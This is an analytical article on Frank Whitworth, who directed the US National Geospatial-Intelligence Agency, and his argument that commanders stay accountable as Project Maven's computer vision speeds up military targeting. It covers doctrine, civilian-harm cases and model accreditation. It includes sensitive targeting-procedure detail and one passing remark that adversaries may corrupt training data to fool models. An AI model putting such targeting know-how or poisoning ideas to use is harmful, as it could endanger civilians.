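# Frank Whitworth on Human Accountability in AI-Assisted Targeting

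## How targeting works, and why Whitworth first doubted Maven (2017–2022)

Frank "Trey" Whitworth is a retired US Navy vice admiral who directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) from June 2022 to November 2025. NGA analyses imagery and maps for the US intelligence community and the military. Under Whitworth it also ran part of Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using artificial intelligence (AI) to find and analyse possible targets. Whitworth holds that software should speed up this work while a human commander answers for every strike. He later endorsed Maven, but he doubted it at first because of a targeting procedure he had worked with for much of his career.

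In the 2003 Iraq war Whitworth worked on relocatable targets, such as missile launchers, which an enemy can move before a strike arrives. He served as intelligence director of a special operations unit, the Naval Special Warfare Development Group, and as the National Security Agency's chief of targets for US Central Command's region, which includes the Middle East. From 2019 to 2022 he was director of intelligence for the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The directorate he led is in charge of the military's rules on protected places and civilian harm.

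### The targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual for operations involving more than one service, describes targeting as a cycle of six phases. Newer editions have replaced it, but the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers the same six. The phases repeat, and a staff can work on several at once. To illustrate them, this section uses an invented case in which the enemy has parked a mobile missile launcher near a school.

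In phase one, the joint force commander, who leads the whole operation, sets objectives and issues guidance. The guidance covers which kinds of target matter most, what criteria staff must use to identify them, what forces may do to them, and who may validate targets on the commander's behalf.

Phase two is target development, in which analysts start from what the enemy can do and work down to single objects. For a missile force, those objects are launchers, resupply vehicles, fuel stores, command links and the roads between them. Each candidate target gets an electronic folder of intelligence, planning and legal information. When the risk of mistaking a place's purpose is high, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the agencies' answers explain the uncertainty but do not limit the commander's authority to strike or shift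 any of the risk to the agencies.

A board then validates the target by confirming that it fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the operation's rules of engagement. This step includes applying distinction, the duty under the law of war to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. The launcher, but not the school, passes validation and goes on a list of valid targets, with any restrictions noted.

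The school belongs on the no-strike list, which covers protected places that forces may not attack unless they lose their protection. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since revised, puts schools, hospitals, religious sites, embassies, refugee camps and dams in the more sensitive of two categories, and housing, markets, stadiums and most power stations in the other. Staff begin the list by searching a shared intelligence database for codes that record what each facility does. A school with the wrong code will not come up in the search, and one with the wrong coordinates will be mapped in the wrong place. The Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for looking for such errors.

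The school loses its protection and becomes a lawful target if the enemy stores weapons in it. A hospital loses its protection only after a warning goes unheeded. Normally only the combatant commander, who heads US forces in a region, or a designated representative may change a place's status, and the command must log the time and the reason. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow exceptions when intelligence confirms military use and the strike cannot wait, or when troops are taking fire from the building. Staff must check every target against the latest version of the list before an attack.

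Phase three matches weapons to targets, and with explosive weapons it brings in collateral damage estimation, a stepwise method for predicting harm to civilians before a strike. The analyst works through five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected places within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still do the job?
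4. How many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Is that harm excessive for the military advantage, and does the decision need to go to a higher level of command?

For the launcher, the third question might lead to a smaller bomb or a different aimpoint. The method has five levels of analysis, from an initial look to a full casualty estimate. An analyst who cannot rule out harm at one level goes on to the next. Imagery used for the estimate should be no more than 90 days old, though the joint force commander can extend that to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. If the casualty estimate exceeds the cutoff for the operation, the target counts as "sensitive" and the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

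This method can look more exact than it is. The weapons data come from tests, combat observations and computer models, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders not to treat the results as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". Their targeting manual also forbids deciding on a strike from the numbers alone. A commander has to weigh the estimate against the military gain, a judgment that lawyers call proportionality and that no level of the method makes.

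In phase four, the commander approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets, and orders go out to the units. In phase five, the units plan each mission and carry out the strike. By then the launcher may have moved, so someone has to establish again what is there and where it is.

This is the point of positive identification (PID), a judgment, with a stated level of confidence, that an object or person is what the attacker believes it to be. Staff base this judgment on how the object or person looks, what signals it gives off, and whether it answers as friendly. For moving or unexpected targets, they use a shorter loop within phase five that the military calls "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess." The "fix" step produces both PID and a location accurate enough to hit. If the sensors then lose the target, the crew usually has to repeat that step.

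At the "target" step, staff validate the target again, check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage and propose options. The target engagement authority, the commander or delegate with the legal power to approve the strike, then decides. Who that is depends on the operation and the target. The joint force commander can delegate much of this power to people closer to the event, but only the joint force commander may class a target as "time-sensitive", which means the force will divert aircraft and accept higher risk to strike it.

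In phase six, assessment, staff work out whether the weapon hit, whether it had the effect they wanted, whom else it hurt, and whether to strike again.

The procedure already allowed for faster strikes before anyone added AI to it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that when one aircraft carries both the camera and the weapon, its crew may find and fix a target almost at once and get approval through a much shorter process. They want the same rigour at speed, but accept that staff will know less about such a target before they hit it. Requiring every strike to pass slowly through every phase would therefore have been stricter than the military's own practice in 2017. The manual does require enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for any strike, fast or slow.

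### What Maven was built to do

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to get AI into military use quickly. Drones were recording far more footage than analysts could watch, so Maven began by applying computer vision to drone video. People label vehicles, buildings and other objects by hand in thousands of images, and a model trained on those labels learns to detect and classify similar objects in new images.

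Marine Colonel Drew Cukor led Maven. The University of Oxford's *Project Maven* (2026), a notice for a talk by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, describes a small crew working in a windowless Pentagon room under a colonel driven by the deaths of US troops and the prospect of war with a China that had its own AI. Much of the public account of Maven's early years comes from Manson. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, Manson (2026) describes waiting for Cukor in the lobby of J.P. Morgan in New York in mid-2024, after almost a year of trying to persuade him to talk.

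Besides a detector, Cukor wanted a digital map with AI in it, on which a user could click a white dot, take the coordinate and target it, Manson told the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He had hoped to get this from Google, an early contractor on Maven. When Google did not renew its contract, he pitched the idea to Palantir, a data-analysis company he already knew. The result was Maven Smart System. Every US combatant command now uses it, Manson said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

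"Maven" therefore refers to two things that people often confuse. NGA Maven builds the computer vision models for imagery and video; NGA took over that work during Whitworth's first year as director. Maven Smart System is the software platform, built mainly by Palantir, that shows detections and other data on a map and supports the steps up to a strike. The two can fail separately. A model can label a bus as a launcher. The platform's map can also show an old record of a building that has since become a school, even if the model is right or plays no part. Whitworth would later run the models but not the platform, and he would not command any of the people who approve strikes with it.

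### The meeting with Cukor

In her book, Manson describes a tense meeting, before Whitworth joined NGA, in which Whitworth questioned Cukor about the programme. He asked whether AI skipped steps in the targeting process, what records would exist, and what would happen "after the bad drop", when a bomb had gone wrong and Congress wanted answers. He also had doubts about the cost. Cukor was an important source for Manson, who told Tech Policy Press that she felt she could not tell Maven's story without speaking to him, so her account of the meeting may partly reflect his view of it.

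Even so, the questions fit Whitworth and his job. The white dot marks a detection, which belongs to the "find" step, and a good coordinate is part of what comes out of "fix". A lawful strike still requires positive identification, validation, the no-strike check, a collateral damage estimate and somebody's approval. If one click takes a user from the dot to a strike request, the map will look the same whether or not people have completed those steps. Better detection would not have settled this, because even a model that never mistook a bus for a launcher would not help a commander judge whether the harm to the school next door was excessive.

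Cukor's side also had a reasonable case. Doing a step faster is different from skipping it, and the manual lets steps run in parallel. The existing process was also flawed. Analysts could not watch all the video, databases held errors, and delay can get people killed when the launcher is about to fire on troops or a town. Someone worried about those deaths could fairly hear Whitworth's questions as a defence of procedure for its own sake.

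The question about records is the hardest to dismiss. Commanders must take all feasible precautions to attack only military objects, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff define "feasible" by the information reasonably available at the time to the people who planned, approved and carried out the attack. Investigators have to reconstruct months later what those people knew. The older process leaves them the target folder, the log of changes to the no-strike list, and the assumptions and uncertainties that staff must give the commander with a collateral damage estimate. If a computer vision model was used, investigators would also need to know which version was running, its confidence level, what the operator saw on the screen and whether anybody checked its output.

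Software can log such things more completely than a tired staff officer can, if someone builds it to do so. The military had a precedent for insisting on this, a technical body that validated the tools for calculating weapon effects because common line-of-sight software might not accurately reproduce what a weapon and its fuze would do. Whitworth was asking for comparable discipline over software used much earlier in the process, when someone first decides that there is something to hit.

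## What Whitworth said as director: machines search, people decide (2022–2024)

NGA took over its share of Maven in January 2023, seven months after Whitworth became director. He had earlier questioned Cukor about the programme and was now accountable for part of it. He stayed wary at first. In August 2024, he told the Defense Writers Group (2024), a forum for reporters who cover the military, that when the Maven team first briefed him as director, he asked mainly about stewardship and return on investment. By the time of that talk, he had long been promoting Maven. In *Remarks as delivered by NGA Director Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth*, Whitworth (2023) told a defence technology conference that NGA Maven had just become a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the Pentagon's budget.

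### Who answers for a strike

Whitworth made his most direct statement in *Transforming Terrain*, a public Council on Foreign Relations interview on 21 November 2024. An audience member asked whether NGA holds decisions that involve AI to different standards from decisions people make alone, and how it handles staff who distrust algorithms. "Accountability is still with a commander," Whitworth replied. He said of Maven Smart System, "It is an enabler to decision-making. It is not a decision-maker." He then discussed NGA's training for people and its reviews of models, but did not address staff who distrust algorithms.

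He was partly describing his orders. He told the same audience that he had not been instructed to let machines decide on strikes. A year earlier, on a Washington AI Network podcast (2023), he had said that removing people from the decision would require a conscious decision at the highest levels, and that he had received no such guidance. A later administration could issue that guidance without contradicting this argument.

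He had already given a stronger reason in his keynote at the main geospatial intelligence conference of 2023, *Remarks as prepared for Vice Adm Frank Whitworth* (Whitworth, 2023). He warned of a "Devolution in Military Affairs", which he defined as "an unmanning of decision-making in the application of force against unwitting actors". On that view, handing such decisions to machines would make warfare worse, whoever authorised it. He asserted this more than he argued for it, but it is a judgment about war and would still apply if orders changed.

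Whitworth's wording was looser on the podcast, where he promised that a human would be "on this loop". In military usage, a person *in* the loop must act before a weapon fires, while a person *on* the loop supervises and can step in. Whitworth seems to have been repeating current jargon, since in the process he described elsewhere, a person approves each strike.

Placing accountability at the end of a long chain raises a harder problem. Massimo Calabresi of *Time*, who chaired the November interview, asked whether companies such as Palantir had to follow the government's rules on AI. Whitworth said yes, and that someone in government still decides whether a product is acceptable. He also said that a dozen subcontractors worked alongside the main contractor. So a company builds a model, an official accepts it, an analyst relies on it and a commander approves the strike. If the model was wrong,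 everyone further up the chain can say that they did not order the strike. The commander can say, perhaps truthfully, that the decision was reasonable on the information available, which is the standard for judging commanders under the law of war.

Good records would help here, as Whitworth had told Cukor. As director, he described how NGA archives its analysts' findings in a searchable form, which he called structured observations. An investigator could learn from them what an analyst saw and reported, but not what the commander had on the screen at the moment of approval.

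### How the work divides

Whitworth placed AI early in the targeting cycle. In the November interview, he said that computer vision is valuable in "target discovery", the part of target development when someone first finds an object that might qualify as a target. Software searches the images and flags possible matches. An analyst examines the flagged object, makes the positive identification and states a level of confidence. The target engagement authority then weighs that confidence along with everything else and decides whether to engage.

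With the launcher parked near a school, the model might flag a long vehicle, and an analyst who knows the area might call it a "probable" launcher. Whitworth said on the podcast that words such as "possible", "probable" and "confirmed" have fixed definitions, though they drive outsiders "nuts". Each campaign's rules of engagement normally set how sure the analyst must be, and he called that threshold a policy decision and a bit of a moving target. A "probable" identification could therefore be enough for a strike in one campaign but not in another.

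Other intelligence, such as intercepted signals, usually adds to the analyst's confidence. But Whitworth said that imagery alone is sometimes "positive enough for fires", meaning good enough to drop a bomb on. In those cases, NGA's identification is the only one. He described the consequence of getting it wrong as a "presidential apology".

He liked to describe the model as a junior colleague, calling it a "digital apprentice" on the podcast and an "entry level analyst" to the Defense Writers Group. He said it would always stay at entry level. The comparison is useful because nobody lets a new analyst's first guess go straight to a commander. But it leaves out that a supervisor can ask an apprentice why a truck looked like a launcher, while a detection on a map may come with only a score.

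The line between searching and deciding was also not entirely clear. According to ExecutiveGov (2024), Whitworth said in his May keynote that Maven found targets faster, but he wanted better computer vision for positive identification. He had assigned that step to analysts, so he evidently expected software to do more of it. In November he described Maven as "ultimately a decision process", and praised Maven Smart System for showing users the available munitions and strike aircraft as well as the target. A commander who sees a target, a confidence level and an available weapon on one screen still makes the choice, but the software has already put together most of what goes into it.

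By June 2025, NGA was routinely issuing some intelligence products that had "not been touched by human hands" and labelling them as such, according to ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel*. These products are not strike decisions, but they mean that NGA chose to have a person check every output for some kinds of work and dropped that check for others.

### Why he wanted software for the search

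Whitworth said in March 2024 that NGA's volume of data from space had grown about fourfold in fifteen years without a steep rise in the agency's budget. He expected the data to grow faster over the next nine years. He illustrated the challenge for analysts with a comparison to the cameras that check travellers' faces at airports.

A face fills about 80 percent of the airport camera's view, while many of the objects NGA looks for fill 0.00002 percent of a satellite image. In an image of 100 million pixels, the face would cover about 80 million and the object about 20. A missile crew is also trying to hide, unlike the traveller, who has walked up to the camera on purpose.

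On the podcast, Whitworth misstated the number as two ten-thousandths of a percent, which would be 200 pixels. The published transcript changes this to "one five-millionth" of a percent, which would be a fifth of a pixel. One five-millionth of the whole view is right, so the words "of a percent" appear to be left over. In his December speech six days later, he gave the figure as two hundred-thousandths of a percent, blamed the slip on the number of zeroes, and asked listeners not to "reverse-engineer" it. He had added "a little bit of fuzz" to protect the true resolution of US satellites. The 20 pixels therefore illustrate scale and are not a reliable guide to what the satellites can see.

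The example illustrates why people cannot search all this imagery unaided, but it does not show that software gets the answer right. The same arithmetic also explains why someone has to check the results. An image of 100 million pixels contains five million patches of 20 pixels, so a model that wrongly flagged only one patch in a million would still raise five false alarms per image. In his 2023 keynote, Whitworth said that NGA had brought more than 18 million Maven detections into its analysts' workflow, where analysts could review them on their own screens. He did not say what share they had reviewed or how many detections had turned out to be wrong.

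### The veterans and the $700 million contract

Whitworth wanted his most experienced people to help with data labelling, the hand-marking of images that models learn from. He often mentioned analysts with thirty or forty years at the agency, and in March 2024 he had just signed a letter of appreciation for someone retiring after forty-six. Such veterans know what a place normally looks like, so they notice when something has changed. He also told the Defense Writers Group that clever adversaries would try to corrupt training data and fool the models, and that he trusted veterans to spot this quickly and have the models corrected.

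Early in his time as director, Whitworth rejected a proposal to encourage early retirement for staff who were less comfortable with IT or AI, in what he called "about the fastest meeting I've ever had". He rejected it because he thought those staff were the ones who could teach the software the difficult cases.

NGA's analysts have little time to label images for AI models. They start the day with a stack of requirements, many of them about warning, which means noticing signs of an attack or crisis early enough to act. They already write structured observations in their own format. Labelling is a separate job, which Whitworth called an "additional tax on their time". He said in November that if he asked an analyst to spend 15 percent of the day on it, the analyst would reasonably ask what warning work to drop.

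NGA decided to pay others to label data. In August 2024 Whitworth announced a request for proposals, later known as Sequoia, with an expected ceiling of more than $700 million. He called it the largest data labelling request in the US government. He hoped labelling would one day become a normal part of an analyst's work, but he would not predict when.

The contract eases the shortage of time but may not solve the shortage of expertise, because a contractor's labeller is unlikely to have spent forty years looking at the same missile base. Labelling routine objects such as parked airliners may not require that experience, but labelling a decoy launcher or a civilian truck that resembles a military one probably does. Whitworth's case for keeping the veterans implies that they should at least write the guidance for such images and check the results, which would take up some of the time the contract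 was meant to save.

### Civilian harm and the Kabul strike

Whitworth summed up NGA's purpose as distinction. He gave good performers a coin inscribed "NGA: Vanguard of Distinction", and said that NGA makes more positive identification calls than any other US agency. He argued that Americans grow up understanding humanity, necessity and proportionality, but that people have to learn to tell a combatant from a civilian in an image.

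He said much less about protected places. He came closest in March 2024, when he criticised Russia's conduct in Ukraine for apparently ignoring, among other things, "distinction of protected facilities". He did not use the words "no-strike" in either Council on Foreign Relations event, the podcast, the 2023 keynote, the December 2023 speech or the session with the Defense Writers Group. This may be because other organisations maintain the no-strike list and NGA specialises in identifying objects. Software can also check targets against the list. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that searches a set distance around a proposed target for entries on that list and any others the commander chooses. Still, the omission left a gap in his public account, because he explained at length how NGA recognises a launcher but said very little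 about how anyone makes sure that the building beside it is still correctly listed as a school.

Whitworth said less about partner countries. Asked on the podcast to compare Israel's standards for identifying targets in Gaza with those of the United States, he left the matter to the president and the cabinet. The journalist Bob Woodward then asked whether NGA gave Israel targeting information. Whitworth said they "wouldn't necessarily call it a target", and Woodward called this "not even a half answer". Whitworth was clearer about Ukraine, which he said decides for itself what to strike. That is consistent with leaving accountability to the commander, but it means NGA's information can contribute to strikes for which no American commander is accountable.

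Whitworth's longest answer on civilian deaths was about the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Jeh Johnson, a former Secretary of Homeland Security, asked him about it on 27 March 2024 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*.

The United States was days from completing its withdrawal from Afghanistan. Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans near the airport. US forces had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla carrying explosives, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023). They watched the driver of a white Corolla, Zemari Ahmadi, for eight hours and then fired a Hellfire missile at the car. Ahmadi had no bomb. The Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to protect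 civilians in war, lists ten civilian dead: Ahmadi, two other adults and seven children, the youngest aged two.

The military first said it had stopped an attack. After a *New York Times* investigation, General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US Central Command, called the strike a tragic mistake and took responsibility for it at a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found no violation of law. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Said thought the original intelligence was probably sound. He told reporters, in remarks carried by Janes, that the failure was in linking it to a particular house and car. His review also found evidence that children were at the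 site two minutes before launch, Kaufman and Liebermann reported for CNN in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*.

When asked whether there were lessons, Whitworth said "always" but did not name one. He contrasted the United States with Russia, and said that dwelling on this strike after twenty years and thousands of munitions showed a country "never satisfied" with its record on distinction. He did not mention that he had been the Joint Staff's director of intelligence at the time of the strike, though that post does not command strikes. Someone with that experience could have said more about how the identification failed.

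Better object detection alone would not have saved Ahmadi. A model asked to find a white Corolla would have identified one correctly, and might have made the crew more certain of the wrong inference. Whitworth's podcast remarks suggest a more helpful use. He said an analyst who has worked for eighteen hours gets tired and may have a bias nobody has noticed, while a machine can provide "another set of eyes". Software that checked the video for children could have given the crew a reason to stop. For this to work, people have to reach their own view before they see the machine's output. Otherwise automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, replaces the bias they started with.

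The Kabul strike is also awkward for the principle that a commander stays accountable. People made every important judgment and a four-star general publicly accepted responsibility, but in December 2021 the Pentagon decided to punish nobody. Human Rights Watch (2021) called this "not surprising but it's still deeply troubling" and urged Congress to consider reforming military justice. A defender of the decision could answer that the crew feared another bombing within hours, that an honest mistake is not a crime, and that the threat of punishment makes people less candid with investigators. Both sides have a point, but they mean different things by accountability. Whitworth never said whether an accountable commander must only explain a bad strike or also face consequences for it. If an explanation is enough, keeping a human in charge protects civilians less than his phrase implies.

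### How far he would let autonomy go

Whitworth objected to removing people from the decision to use force, not to unmanned weapons themselves. In his 2023 keynote he described a "reluctant" revolution in military affairs, in which drones and other uncrewed systems take over much of the fighting while American troops, who feel honour-bound to be there themselves, resist the change. He argued that adversaries would not share that reluctance and would eventually force the United States to follow.

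In November 2024, while explaining target discovery, Whitworth asked whether it would eventually become autonomous and answered, "Don't know." He thought autonomy was "certainly not an American way of war for offensive operations" but would probably come for defence, and he deferred to his chain of command. On the podcast he had given a defensive example, which he called very hypothetical, of people training software to go after an enemy's autonomous vehicles. This fits the word "unwitting" in his definition of devolution, because an incoming drone is not an unsuspecting person. There may also be no time to ask a commander about it.

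Defence is a wide category, however. The Kabul strike was officially self-defence, and Whitworth described it as "a self-defense scenario". A rule that allowed autonomy for any defensive strike would have allowed that one, which hit a car with a family around it. He was presumably thinking of the much narrower case of machines shooting at machines, but he did not limit autonomy to that case.

Whitworth went further in March 2024, when an audience member asked about the future of drones. The Pentagon's Replicator programme was buying large numbers of autonomous vehicles, and he wanted NGA's best tools for positive identification "baked into what's carried on that autonomous vehicle". He said this applied especially to defence, "but on offense if that's what is needed".

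That would move the analysts' work to before the mission. They would train and test the model, and the drone would then identify objects none of them had seen. With a working radio link, a commander could still look at the picture and approve each shot. But jamming is common in Ukraine, and a drone that loses its link must either hold fire or act on its own identification. Whitworth did not say which he would want an attacking drone to do.

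## Standards for people and models, and much faster targeting (2024–2025)

By the end of 2024 Whitworth was one of Maven's most prominent supporters. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) writes that the head of NGA went from a "pointed skeptic" to "fully sold" within a few years. The review does not name Whitworth.

Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2024 that Maven made target discovery faster and more complete. He also liked how the platform connected intelligence staff with the people who run operations and supply. He said "this isn't an experiment" and that several four-star commanders were "really happy" with Maven.

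Whitworth had also learned from his own career why the steps of targeting matter and why they need to be quick. When an audience member asked about missile launchers disguised as civilian vehicles, he recalled his work on relocatable targets in the Iraq war as "one of the hardest things I've ever done".

The software had improved too. In Somalia, where the Maven team first sent its models in 2017, more than half of their detections were wrong, and special operators disconnected them, according to Kraus. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the labels flickered on and off because the software judged each frame of video separately. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), Manson says the models also performed poorly at first with snow and tanks in Ukraine in 2022, but companies retrained them overnight on images of Russian armour. Kraus reports that the Army's 18th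 Airborne Corps was soon using Maven to pass Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on the busiest. Whitworth's early doubts and later praise were therefore about partly different products.

He had also worried about cost, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that making Maven a program of record helped NGA ensure that the government was "not paying twice". A less flattering explanation for his change of mind is that his agency now had a stake in the programme, though that does not make his reasons insincere. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven Smart System, found that Maven's leaders had shifted money from intelligence analysis to artillery, at the expense of the intelligence community's plans. NGA's takeover put part of Maven back under an intelligence agency.

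### GREAT: a course and a pledge

Whitworth thought it was NGA's job to set and enforce standards for this software. He began with the people who build it, through GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT), a course for everyone who works on NGA's AI code. Analysts draw GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, from imagery and maps.

The course covers four principles of the law of war: distinction, proportionality, humanity (which forbids needless suffering) and necessity (which limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires). At the end, each student pledges to uphold them. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's public account of its AI work, adds that GREAT teaches developers and users to assess the risks of applying AI to intelligence.

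Software engineers may never have had to think about these principles, but some of their choices depend on them. For example, someone has to decide how high a model's confidence score must be before it flags a vehicle as a launcher. With a lower threshold, the model detects more launchers but also mislabels more buses as launchers. An engineer who understands distinction is more likely to consider what those errors could mean for civilians.

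The GREAT course does less for soldiers who use NGA Maven. In November 2024 Whitworth said that NGA was finding ways to offer it to people in military commands. Six months later he announced that Maven had 20,000 users, but he did not say how many had taken the course.

Those users also need to know how the equipment fails. Manson gave Tech Policy Press an example from Afghanistan in 2001, when US troops were calling in a strike with a device whose battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans. A soldier who knew the law of war perfectly could still make that mistake. Manson concluded that operators need training on the technology and its worst cases before they meet them in the field.

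Probasco saw some of this teaching at an exercise in June 2023, where company engineers sat beside soldiers and marines, showed them how to use Maven Smart System and noted what frustrated them. That can work well for one targeting cell, but a force with tens of thousands of users probably needs a formal course and a test.

### AGAIM: grading the models

NGA launched AGAIM, the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, as a pilot in August 2024. Whitworth said that models were becoming more plentiful, and he wanted anyone thinking of using one to know how much scrutiny it had been through. He described four levels to the Council on Foreign Relations:

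1. Reviewers look at the documentation, the certification of the people involved and the training regimen.
2. They examine the data that went into building the model.
3. They compare the model's outputs with its inputs.
4. Whitworth did not describe this level, and said that NGA "probably won't get to" it for a while.

He modelled AGAIM on collateral damage estimation, but the levels work in opposite ways. A strike that stops at level one of collateral damage estimation is comparatively safe, because only the doubtful cases move up. In AGAIM, a model moves up by passing, so a model at level one has good paperwork, but nobody has yet examined its training data or its results for accreditation. An officer used to collateral damage estimation could easily assume that a level-one model is comparatively safe.

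A high casualty estimate sends the decision to a more senior person, whereas Whitworth presented AGAIM as information for whoever wants to use a model, and did not say that a low AGAIM level would keep a model out of targeting. In his May 2025 keynote, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, he encouraged other organisations to "seek AGAIM" and promised a quick process, unlike the "onerous" security approval that government software normally needs.

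Whitworth announced in that speech that NGA had accredited two models, one that NGA Maven used and one that a partner in the intelligence community had developed. He did not say what level either had reached.

Two is a small number for nine months' work, though the people running a pilot have to write its criteria before they can apply them. Keeping reviews current may be harder than starting them, because the level-two review of a model's training data goes out of date every time someone retrains the model on new images. In the same speech, Whitworth praised GAMBLER, a tool that lets troops in the field train a new model in hours or days instead of months. According to Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven Smart System in 90-day cycles with at least 21 companies.

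Accreditation is useful to a commander because it shows that outsiders have read the documentation and, at the higher levels, looked at the data and checked the results. It cannot show that the model is right about the vehicle on the screen today. A hypothetical model might, in tests, flag 95 percent of launchers and wrongly flag 1 percent of ordinary trucks. At a missile base with 10 launchers and 20 trucks, nearly all of its flags would be correct. On a road network with 10 launchers and 2,000 trucks, the same model with the same accreditation would flag 9 or 10 launchers and about 20 trucks, so roughly two flags in three would be wrong.

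Soldiers told Probasco that an algorithm became less accurate when the weather changed. Whitworth said that NGA sets standards that support positive identification, but that the president, the defense secretary and the engagement authorities to whom they delegate are responsible for ensuring it.

### How much faster?

Whitworth described 2025 as NGA's "unchained phase" with AI, after a Van Halen song. Most of the figures in his May keynote were about growth and speed.

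He said that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, who accessed it through more than 35 military tools, and that their number had more than quadrupled since March 2024. Articles about Maven often attribute this figure to the wrong product. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) attributes it to NGA Maven, as Whitworth did, and separately reports that the Army had bought $795 million in new licences for Maven Smart System that week. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead gives 20,000 as the number of users of Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform. It then extrapolates to about 80,000 users in 2026 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

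The cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had more than 2,000 people. Whitworth said that a team of 20 at Fort Bragg, the home of the 18th Airborne Corps, had recently matched and even exceeded its performance. Probasco had published the comparison nine months earlier, saying only that the corps matched the older cell. The corps did so in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The figure of 20 leaves out the engineers who build and retrain the software and the people who label its images. The comparison is still good evidence that software can replace a great deal of clerical work, but it does not show that 20 people would make as few mistakes as 2,000 in a real campaign.

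Other figures measure shorter stretches of the process. Whitworth said that in a recent exercise one unit, which he did not name, cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, gave more detail in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in a satellite image and the system sent the data to a Marine missile unit. That "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, more than twelve hours, but by 2024 it took less than one minute. Much of the original time was presumably spent moving data between systems, and that kind of delay does not make anyone safer.

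Whitworth also said that the models' latency, the time they need to process an image and produce detections, had improved by 80 percent in a year. For example, if an image once took ten minutes to process, it would now take two. He said that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, and then said that the best way to measure a year was by how quickly the models reach a conclusion. A fast model can still be wrong, and NGA gives no error rates, though it lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the objectives Maven has helped commands with.

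Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 possible targets a day before it included large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and 5,000 afterwards, Manson told GZERO Media (2026). According to CSIS, an unnamed NGA official quoted in her book credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Dividing 1,000 by ten gives about 100 possible targets a day before either technology was added.

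The two gains come from different parts of the work. Computer vision finds objects, while language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision and do not find the targets themselves, Manson told Bateman. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can look for patterns across thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. These uses go well beyond the searching that Whitworth had emphasised in 2024.

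### More time to think, or less?

Whitworth also mentioned an Army goal for units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds for the whole unit. If 20 people share the work equally, each has 72 seconds per decision. This is only an illustration, because the 20 people come from an exercise, the 1,000 decisions are a goal, and nobody has shown a team of 20 sustaining that rate in combat.

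The case for speed starts with how analysts used to spend their time. In a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS, Cukor said that people spent 97 percent of it gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. At that ratio, a target that took 100 minutes to prepare would get three minutes of analysis. If software gathered the data instantly, the analyst could study one target for the full 100 minutes, or 33 targets for three minutes each. Commanders decide which they want, and a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests that the Army wants something closer to the second.

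Analysts could still have a reasonable amount of time for the hard decisions if most decisions are easy. If 900 of the 1,000 are obvious dismissals that take 20 seconds each, a team of 20 has nine minutes of one person's time left for each of the other 100. But if all 100 then go to one commander for approval within the hour, the commander has 36 seconds for each. Whitworth's principle would then hold the person with the least time accountable. Delegating approval to more people would allow more time for each decision, but it would also move decisions further down the chain of command.

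Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, accept both sides of this argument. They studied how similar software could plan ammunition supply and air missions, and expect it to free people for work that needs human judgment. The risks they list include pressure to cut the time or staff for complex judgments, less cross-checking, and weaker critical thinking among people who rely on the software. They add that speeding up a process rarely helps much unless the military also changes who decides, who validates and who oversees.

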